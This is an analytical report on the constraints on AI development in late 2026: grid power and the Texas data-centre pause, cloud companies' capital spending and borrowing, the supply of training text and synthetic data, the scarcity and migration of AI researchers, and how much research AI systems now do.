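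China adds generating capacity several times faster than the United States, although much of it is solar, which produces less energy per gigawatt than a gas plant can. Chinese AI developers are short of advanced chips rather than power, which is the main reason they rent data centres abroad. Computing needs both chips and power, so China's advantage in power adds little to its computing capacity for now, but it would quickly become valuable if the chip shortage eased.

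### Who decides: the Texas pause

Several authorities in the United States can each block a large data centre, and none can approve one alone. These are the main ones in Texas.

| Who decides | What they control |
|---|---|
| Utilities | Building the connection |
| ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid | Studies of new loads and permission to switch them on |
| Public Utility Commission | The terms and cost of connecting |
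| Texas Commission on Environmental Quality | Air and stormwater permits |
| Governor and legislature | Orders to the agencies, and the law they apply |
| Local authorities | Tax breaks and other local terms |

In December 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests from large power users for more than 225 gigawatts (ERCOT, 2025). By August 2026 it had more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The highest demand the Texas grid had ever met was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). Much of the queue was speculative, and some developers had probably applied in several places for a project they meant to build in only one.

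On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT stopped its first group study of large users the same day, and also stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* points out that the order didn't cover data centres that supplied their own power or lay outside ERCOT's area. The order therefore gave developers another reason to build gas plants. But gas plants need air permits, and on 21 September Abbott told the environmental commission to stop issuing permits for data centres.

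The permit pause was short and incomplete. Some construction permits went through during it, and the commission suspended them after campaigners noticed, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and by 16 November the commission was issuing permits again. The first seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

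Kern treats this as the end of the freeze in practice, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. A developer can therefore have a permit to build but no permission to connect. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

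It is too early to say how much computing the pause has delayed. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings in Abilene came online around 1 November, during the grid pause, which suggests that the most advanced projects continued. Developers could also build in another state, though New York has its own moratorium.

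The audit has already produced better data. The Public Utility Commission had asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. After Abbott made grid connections depend on the answers, ERCOT received responses from 93 per cent of 465 projects. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 127.9 gigawatts in a second tier, and excluded another 302.2 gigawatts from the group study. If only the top tier gets built, the 474-gigawatt queue will have been about seven times the actual demand.

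### Money buys the other inputs

A shortage of money would hold back everything else. The four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The table combines company forecasts from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) with Financial Times figures from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates minus its capital spending.

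| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Investors expect the four companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*. That would bring their total for 2026 and 2027 to about $1.7 trillion. The IEA's electricity projection implies that the world will invest $3.9 trillion in data centres from 2026 to 2030. The four companies' two-year total would equal over two-fifths of that, though some of their spending goes elsewhere, including to Amazon's warehouses. Even so, either the IEA's projection is too low, spending will slow sharply, or each dollar is buying less computing as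 chips and memory get more expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their plans show up largely in other companies' spending. Quartz reported in May that Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and SoftBank, had planned about 7 of its intended 10 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $400 billion. That is about $57,000 per kilowatt, and at the same rate the full 10 gigawatts would cost $570 billion. Epoch expects New Carlisle, which supplies Anthropic, to grow to 1,925 megawatts by 2028. At the IEA's costs, the expansion would take another $36 billion to $44 billion. Amazon would pay most of that, so adding it to Amazon's capital spending would count it twice.

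### When could investors become the limit?

The four cloud companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits. In the first nine months of 2025, their businesses generated $144 billion more cash than they spent on capital projects. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

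Wells Fargo analysts cited by Mint estimate that bonds have paid for about a third of AI capital spending this year, a larger share than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Zeng's *AI Debt Risks Mount* reports that Goldman Sachs also puts the share at a third for the large cloud companies, rising to 35 per cent in 2027. But Goldman's forecast of $296 billion in new debt for 2026 would be about 40 per cent of the four companies' spending, so the forecast may cover more companies or include refinancing. Both shares also miss some borrowing. Meta, for example, owns only 20 per cent of some data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the buildings, so much of the borrowing won't appear as its own.

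Money is not yet the main limit on how much the large cloud companies can build. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Investment-grade companies now pay 0.95 percentage points more interest than the US government, up from 0.74 a year ago. On the $440 billion that Goldman expects the large cloud companies to borrow in 2027, that increase would add less than $1 billion a year in interest.

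Lenders would limit how much computing can be built if they refused to buy enough bonds at any interest rate the companies could justify. At this year's pace, the four companies' businesses would generate about $660 billion of cash in a full year. If that grew by 24 per cent in 2027, as it did this year, spending $1 trillion would leave a gap of about $180 billion. With no growth, the gap would be about $340 billion. Goldman's forecast implies that lenders could fill either gap, but the companies also need cash for dividends and old debts.

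Brill (2026), a bond manager at the investment company Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. Other investors share some of his concern. The rating agency S&P Global has lowered its outlook for Meta to negative and expects the company's free cash flow to stay negative beyond 2028. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, however, says the company can fund its plans, and its cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent. Meta has also turned to selling shares, with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. These chip makers profit from AI spending, so if that spending fell, they might have less money to offer when Meta needed it most.

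Companies with weaker credit would run short of money first. A bond manager cited in UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech's AI debt more closely* says that Oracle's and SpaceX's bonds trade as if their credit ratings were much lower than they are. OpenAI relies on Oracle for Abilene, so a credit squeeze could slow OpenAI's expansion while Google could still borrow. If lenders pulled back more widely, developers would probably withdraw requests from queues like ERCOT's, and power might stop being scarce even if no new power stations were built.

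## Is training data running out, and who can withhold it?

Training a model takes data as well as chips, power and money, so developers could build every data centre they have planned and still run short of data. The risk of a shortage depends on the stage of training, because each stage uses a different kind of data.

### What goes in at each stage

Pretraining uses far more data than any other stage of training. A developer collects web pages, books, papers and computer code, filters out the worst material and trains the model to predict the next token. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company. The larger, Pro, learned from 27 trillion tokens of text and then from 3 trillion more that included images, video and sound.

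The developer then has people who know a subject write answers for the model to imitate, or rate the model's answers so that it learns which are better. These datasets are tiny compared with the web, but someone has to make each item.

In reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error, the data are the tasks it attempts. *UI-Mate* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer programs, lists what a usable task needs: an instruction, a starting state, a finished state to compare with, and a program that checks the result. That program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state. Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the four parts have to be consistent with each other.

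Developers can use synthetic data at any of these stages. For example, a model might rewrite web pages for pretraining or invent tasks for reinforcement learning.

### How much public text is there?

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The revised version estimates when the largest training datasets will be as large as the entire stock of public text written by people.

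They estimate the stock from Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, their simulation gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on 10 to 40 per cent of it without losing much performance. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, which makes the usable part worth three to five times its size. With middle values for both adjustments, the effective stock is

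$$510 \text{ trillion} \times 0.2 \times 4 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

In 2024 the largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in

$$\frac{\ln(400/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

That leads to 2028. The full model, which adds a second projection based on how much computing developers will be able to afford, has the same median date and a range from 2026 to 2032. The date could come about a year sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a small model on more text than would be best for the training budget because small models are cheaper to run.

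Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find other data or learn to use less data, so they didn't predict that progress would stop. They ruled out paying people to write more because of the cost. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Have datasets kept growing?

The datasets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken the largest dataset to about 58 trillion tokens by 2026. Xiaomi's smaller model, Flash, used 48 trillion, including 26 trillion in its text-only stage. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data for Meta's Llama 4 models at up to 40 trillion. The companies with the largest training runs mostly keep such figures secret, so the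 largest dataset could well be on the trend or above it.

The figure of 400 trillion tokens counts the same text about four times, so the stock of distinct, good-quality text is closer to 100 trillion tokens. If Xiaomi used each text only once, its text-only stage already used the equivalent of a quarter of that stock.

The supply also grows slowly. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and the shortage is worst for good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) claims that compute is no longer the primary bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with the chip shortage of late 2026.

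### Can models write the missing text?

The simplest response to a shortage is to reuse the text, but *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that, with a fixed pool of text, loss stops improving at a finite amount of compute. The limit depends partly on the training method.

Developers may get more out of limited text by rewriting it. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text. For each model they wanted to train, they first trained another of the same size on that text and had it rewrite the pages as tutorials, tables, lists of common questions or mathematical explanations. The rewriter's training included only 1,000 examples from a stronger model, so it could add little outside knowledge.

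Training on a mix of original text and rewrites beat the best result from the original text alone at all four model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model started to get worse after three passes over the original text alone. With enough compute for 24 passes, the best mixture tested for that model was 71 per cent rewrites. On question answering, however, the original text did better at small compute budgets.

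Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much less hopeful. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on original text plus repeats or paraphrases, and estimated how much new text the additions were worth:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the original text and $D'$ the added text. $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. $\eta$ is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a new one, so 1 means equal value and 0 means no value. As the developer adds more text, $\eta$ falls so fast that $\eta D'$ approaches a ceiling. The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of the original text for a model with 20 tokens of original text per parameter, calculated from the fitted constants.

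| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | About 11 times | About 18 times |
| 600 million | About 4 times | About 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | About 1.5 times | About 0.03 times |

If the last row is right, paraphrasing is almost useless for any model of commercial interest. But that row is an extrapolation to a model twelve times larger than the largest one trained.

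Roberts and colleagues dispute it with a model of 22 billion parameters. When rewrites made up 32 per cent of its training text, its average error was 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 with web text alone. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the experiment had plenty of original text and the rewrites weren't making up for a shortage. The model that produced the rewrites had also learned from code and mathematics that the web text lacked. About a third of the average gain came from programming languages, and there was no gain on one large sample of ordinary English web pages.

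Their compute budget also implies that the model was trained on only about 75 billion tokens, or 3.4 per parameter. In Qin and colleagues' formula, paraphrasing does best when text is scarce relative to model size. Xiaomi's Pro model had about 30 tokens per parameter and about 700 per active parameter. Neither experiment shows what rewriting does for a large model with that much text.

Kazdan and colleagues give a reason to expect the benefit to shrink. They compared how a document and its translation would each change a model's parameters during training. The two changes had little in common in small models but were much more alike in more capable ones. A capable model may therefore learn little from a paraphrase that would still be useful to a small one. They also found that a synthetic collection started to run short of variety at about a tenth the size that ordinary web text did.

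Rewriting can probably stretch the supply of text, but it is unproven as a replacement. Using a stronger model to rewrite the text might not help much. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that results from existing methods for teaching a model the contents of a set of documents levelled off, even when a much larger model wrote the training text.

### Tasks as a substitute for text

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. If so, progress depends less on the supply of web text, and more on the supply of good tasks, than it did in 2022.

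*MiMo-V2.6* gives evidence that training a model on tasks improves it. At each step of reinforcement learning, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each. Over the whole run, which cost $2.6 million, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi reported these results itself, and they don't show how much of the gain came from the tasks and how much from the extra compute.

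Developers can also create more training tasks by combining the ones they have. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes combining 300 environments with checkable answers, such as puzzles and coding problems, into tens of thousands of harder ones. Models trained on the combined environments became better at reasoning in general.

It is less clear how far skills from checkable tasks carry over to other work. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.8, and on a test of open-ended answers from 26.5 to 64.2. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed at 43.4. Training on checkable questions from the web lowered the GPQA score to 38.9. Results from one small model aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a developer who wants a particular skill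 may need training tasks in that field.

### Why data is an odd input

In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) argue that data needs its own term in the production function, alongside capital, labour and technology. They do not specify the function's form, including how easily compute can replace data.

Many companies can use the same data at once, as they can with ideas, but its value depends on what the buyer already has. A set of chemistry problems is worth little to a company that owns a similar one. Buyers also struggle to judge quality in advance, because once they have seen the data they can copy it. These features make a standard market price unlikely, and most sales are private deals.

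Training doesn't use data up, but data can become less useful over time. Facts go out of date, test questions lose their value once they leak into training material, and text from models mixes with text from people. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) reports a test in which each generation of a model trained entirely on the previous generation's output. After eight generations, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen from 33.5 to 126.9. It rose only slowly when the training data included some human text, so contamination of the web seems more likely to degrade models gradually than to make them collapse suddenly.

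Old collections of web pages also become more valuable as text from language models contaminates newer ones, because nobody can produce more of the old pages. Roberts and colleagues, for example, kept only pages archived before 2023 to reduce the amount of such text in their data.

### Who can refuse to supply it?

Website owners can put a file on their site that asks crawlers (programs that collect pages) to stay away, or they can require a login. The file works only if the crawler obeys it. It also doesn't remove copies that others have already made, such as the more than 250 billion pages in Common Crawl, a public archive. Website owners therefore have more control over new text than old, which matters most for models that need recent information.

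Publishers and platforms can sell what they hold. The table gives examples from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's list of 24 major deals.

| Supplier | Buyer | Data | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archive | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, half to the author |
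| Mercor | Several developers | Experts' work | About $450 million a year in revenue |

News Corp's content licence is the only one on the list marked as exclusive. A publisher that sells to one developer can usually still sell to that developer's rivals, and one that refuses everybody withholds only a small part of the available text. Platforms with private conversations hold far more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that content platforms and messaging apps each have around a quadrillion tokens. But they say training on such data would gravely violate users' privacy, and its quality is probably low. Meta controls a lot of this text through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it competes with the developers who might want it.

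Courts could change the cost of pretraining more than any single publisher could. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books it had used without permission, or about $3,000 per book. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not, so the payment isn't really a price for training.

The settlement shows what general licensing might cost. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens. At $3,000 a book, the text for Xiaomi's Pro model would cost about $650 billion, nearly as much as the four largest cloud companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. Nobody would pay book prices for ordinary web pages, but even 1 per cent of that price would come to $6.5 billion. Developers depend heavily on using most text without paying for it. The law is still unclear, and a settlement doesn't bind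 other courts.

Companies that supply expert work have less power to withhold it, because a developer can hire experts directly or through another company. However, a rival developer can buy a stake in a supplier. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which organises people to label and check data, and could in principle use its influence to keep that work from competitors.

Governments can restrict data through privacy law, as the European Union does with personal records. They also fund some of the best public collections, including the Protein Data Bank and Europe's Copernicus satellite images. Closing these collections would probably harm scientific models more than chatbots. Private companies also control valuable records. Tempus, for example, has a deal worth $200 million over three years for anonymised patient and genetic data.

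### Is data the bottleneck?

General text is probably not the main limit on frontier developers in late 2026. They are waiting for chips, and disclosed datasets are still well below the estimated stock of text. The wait for chips is imperfect evidence, since a company that ran out of text could still use chips for reinforcement learning or to generate synthetic data. Text could limit pretraining within a few years, especially if rewriting text helps large models as little as Qin and colleagues expect.

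Specialised data looks scarcer. Good examples in medicine or advanced mathematics take experts' time to produce, and for many kinds of work no program can check the answer. Developers can buy much of this data, so the shortage mainly means added cost and delay for a rich developer, but it may be a real bottleneck for a smaller one. No single supplier seems able to withhold enough data to stop a frontier company.

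Spending would be a useful check, but developers don't publish what they spend on data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that no public figures link each company's training data to its models' performance and revenue. The payments they list can't simply be added up, because they include annual licences, company takeovers and a legal settlement. News Corp's licence works out at about $50 million a year, or 1 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Even complete accounts would understate how much developers need general text, since they pay almost nothing for most of it.

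## How scarce are AI researchers, and who can attract or hold them?

A developer can hire a chemist by the hour to write training examples, but people who can decide what the model should learn next, or work out why a training run went wrong, are much harder to find. Estimates of how scarce these people are, and which country has them, depend heavily on whom the analyst counts.

### Who counts as talent?

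The broadest counts include anyone who publishes research on AI. China has about 30,000 active researchers by that measure, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, La Nación's Spanish version of an Economist analysis, cites the data company Digital Science, which puts China ahead of the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Yet the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says the United States has more AI talent than any other country. The two claims may differ because Stanford also tracks developers, many of whom never publish.

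Most trackers use a narrower group, researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that takes about a quarter of submissions. An even narrower group is the people who worked on a particular frontier model, who can be counted when the developer publishes their names. The choice of group affects estimates of how many researchers trained or worked in China, as the table shows. The first three rows come from La Nación, and the last two from Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's analysis of the seven main papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for the Hoover Institution (2026).

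| Group | Link to China |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions | About 35% have a Chinese first degree |
| 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | 15% have at least one Chinese degree |
| Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, from a leaked list | Half come from China |
| 271 DeepSeek authors with known careers | 53.5% have worked only at Chinese institutions |
| 31 DeepSeek authors who are on all seven papers | 32% have worked only at Chinese institutions |

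America's reliance on Chinese researchers could therefore be between 15 and 50 per cent. The GPT-5 figure is probably too low for researchers alone, because the list also includes marketing, design and leadership staff. At DeepSeek, the core team has noticeably more foreign experience than the full list of authors.

Those 31 people are the closest thing to a count of who can run a large training project at one company. If ten other developers had core teams of the same size, there would be about 340 such people worldwide, which is a guess but far fewer than 30,000.

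### Where do the conference authors work?

The longest series on conference authors began with MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. For the second edition, MacroPolo took a random sample of 186 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and looked up where their 867 authors had studied and worked, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It used the country of an author's first degree as a proxy for country of origin. It reported a margin of error of 7 percentage points, about what one would expect from 186 independent observations. Treating the 867 authors as independent would have given about 3 points, but that would understate the error because co-authors often work at the same institution.

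Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. They used AI tools to trace 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The table combines their results with MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The MacroPolo workplace shares come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Carnegie's sample size for 2022 comes from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

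| | MacroPolo, 2019 | MacroPolo, 2022 | Carnegie, 2022 | Carnegie, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |

Measuring changes within each pair of columns is safest. Comparing MacroPolo's 42 per cent for 2022 with Carnegie's 34 per cent for 2025 gives an American decline of 8 points, while Carnegie's own figures give 12.

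Carnegie's larger sample has hardly any sampling error, but it may have a bias that MacroPolo's did not. Hindustan Times notes that Carnegie relied on authors who keep structured profiles of their education and employment. If researchers in one country keep fewer such profiles, the shares will be wrong however many people Carnegie traces. The Economist's analysis is a useful check because it used a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It put about 37 per cent of top researchers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. That roughly agrees with Carnegie's 41 per cent, given a margin of error of about 4 points.

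Shares also don't show how much the whole group grew. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022. If the authors Carnegie traced are typical, the number working in the United States roughly doubled over the next three years, from 4,400 to 8,700, while the number in China quadrupled, from 2,600 to 10,500. America's share fell because the number in China grew faster. Some of the growth in both countries came from the conference accepting more than twice as many papers.

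A bigger problem for anyone interested in frontier developers is that their staff publish less than academics do. In the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions, Google fell from first place in 2022, and Peking University is now first. Google may have lost researchers, or it may just let them publish less. The ranking itself is uncertain, because another count of the same conference, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, puts Tsinghua University first and Google second.

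### Are people the bottleneck?

The best-known evidence that researchers are scarcer than computing power comes from a survey that CSET ran in June and July 2022 (*Compute Survey 2022*). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 500 participants were more concerned about limits on talent and data than about access to computing power, with few differences between universities and companies.

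Other answers in the survey put more weight on compute. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, 59 per cent of respondents thought compute had been the main driver of AI progress over the previous ten years, though only 40 per cent expected it to be over the next ten. More than three-quarters cited a lack of computing power as a reason for revising their projects. CSET itself warned that researchers may overrate their own importance.

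The survey also covered AI research as a whole, most of which needed few chips. Musser, lead author of CSET's 2023 report on the survey, argued that policy should serve the whole field rather than "a few important but anomalous language models". This is a fair point about research policy, but those models have since become the main reason for the chip shortage. The survey ended months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a historical baseline for the wider field but poor evidence about frontier developers.

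Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at frontier developers grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. The number of NeurIPS authors grew by about 39 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total staff includes sales and operations, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly. Even so, the developers were very probably hiring faster than the supply of elite researchers grew, and so taking them from universities, other companies and neighbouring fields.

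That can't continue for long, and training new researchers is slow. Going from a first degree to a doctorate usually takes eight years or more, longer than it takes to build a chip factory. Employers can retrain physicists or software engineers much faster, but a retrained physicist won't have run a large training project.

Researchers are also a large expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The share may have risen or fallen since then. Suppose a developer's staff grows 2.5-fold a year and its chips 3.3-fold, as in the earlier example of research spending, while the cost per chip stays the same. Pay per person would have to rise by 32 per cent a year to keep the staff share at a third. Without pay rises, the share would fall to 27 per cent after one year. A falling share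 therefore would not prove that researchers had become easier to find.

### Who can make researchers move or stay?

A government can block a chip's export and a cloud company can refuse to rent it out, but an employer can only make it expensive for a researcher to leave. Employers usually do this with high pay and with shares that the researcher receives over several years and partly loses by quitting early. Companies in California, where many American developers have their headquarters, depend especially on pay and shares because the state doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

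American employers used to have an advantage in pay. Ma says that Chinese companies now pay fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). City AM reports that China attracts researchers back from abroad with salaries, research funding and government-backed incentives.

The United States has still kept most of the AI researchers it already had. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. In 2022, CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found the same figure, 87 per cent, for leading researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad.

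The data on DeepSeek's authors seem to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings, but they can't show how many of all the Chinese researchers trained in America go home. Of those who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China, and the Hoover Institution concludes that America trains researchers who then leave. But everyone in that sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most were bound to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's design suits the question much better, although their sample of 100 people is small.

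A head count also understates the effect of those who left. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2.

America's weakness is in attracting new people. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, with a fall of 80 per cent in the last year. Those figures imply that arrivals had fallen by about 45 per cent before the last year, so most analyses from before 2025 do not cover the steepest part of the drop.

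The Carnegie Endowment reports a net American gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025. That number matches the difference between how many of the traced authors work in the United States and how many took their first degree there, so it would include someone who moved in 2005. Stanford's figure measures recent arrivals, so the two are compatible. If arrivals stay this low, Carnegie's number should eventually fall as well.

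Governments can influence these movements at the border. InfoCom describes the main rules on each side as they stood in October 2026:

- The United States restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in China's programme for sharing technology between civilian and military users.
- China can stop its citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they have broken export controls in a way that threatens its industrial or technological security.

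The Chinese rule applies only to people who have broken export controls, so it is narrower than a travel ban on AI researchers. How much it affects researchers will depend on how often officials treat what someone knows as controlled technology. The American rule is meant to prevent the transfer of technology, but it can also increase the number of researchers available to Chinese companies. In Carnegie Endowment's data, the share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. Ma and Yang think visa restrictions and better jobs at home probably both contributed. They don't separate the two effects, so the data can't show how many people would come if the United States relaxed its rules.

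Researchers had also become less mobile before the latest restrictions. In 2022, 42 per cent of those in MacroPolo's sample worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019. The pandemic fell between those dates, so visa rules may not explain the whole decline.

### How much of the work can AI systems do?

Developers could need fewer people if AI systems took over some of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude did most of the work while people supervised. The share in February was less than 1 per cent. The estimate is based on the 378 kinds of task described earlier, which Anthropic's own models rated.

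Even if the 26 per cent is right, it frees up less labour than one might expect. Suppose the tasks have to grow in step, and Claude needs no human time at all for the ones it leads. The staff could then concentrate on the other 74 per cent and finish

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as much research. Supervision takes time, so this part of the gain must be below 35 per cent. Claude also helps people with the tasks it doesn't lead, which could add considerably more.

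OpenAI's evidence is that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it is now 10 per cent, it started at 0.1 per cent and can't rise 100-fold again. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI's managers think AI assistance is worth the compute, but it doesn't show how much research the assistance produced.

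Independent estimates are lower than the companies' own. Cunningham and colleagues compare the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Both figures are self-reports, and they come from different groups of people. When METR researchers measured productivity directly in 2025, they found that AI tools made engineers slower. Those tools are now badly out of date, but the result is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

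The increase in code output is even larger. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This alone doesn't show that research went eight times as fast, because AI systems can write long code as easily as short code.

The gains are also uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they fail most complex debugging problems. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that AI systems were weak both at judging which research to pursue and at carrying it out. However, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview against human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research, the model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from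 2025. People may therefore not keep an advantage in research judgement for long, though Anthropic was testing its own model and the result needs outside confirmation.

AI systems currently seem to be easing the shortage of people who write and optimise code much more than the shortage of people who can fix a failing training run. If the two kinds of work are complements, cheaper coding will make people who can fix training runs more valuable. A company could then need fewer engineers but pay more for its most experienced researchers.

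### From a shortage of people to a shortage of chips

An AI system that does a researcher's work needs inference compute. At $2 per chip-hour, an H100 that runs all year costs about $17,500, so an employer could rent 20 of them for the $350,000 a year that a researcher might cost. If OpenAI used a tenth of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 for AI assistance, those 174,000 H100-equivalents would cost as much at that rate as 8,700 such researchers. Nobody outside the company can check whether the AI running on them would do as much research.

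While chips are scarce, using AI systems as researchers costs more than the chips' rental price, because a developer that can't get more chips has to take them from experiments or from paying customers. Using AI instead of hiring people therefore eases the shortage of researchers but worsens the shortage of chips, and the developer could end up with more proposed experiments and fewer chips to run them on.

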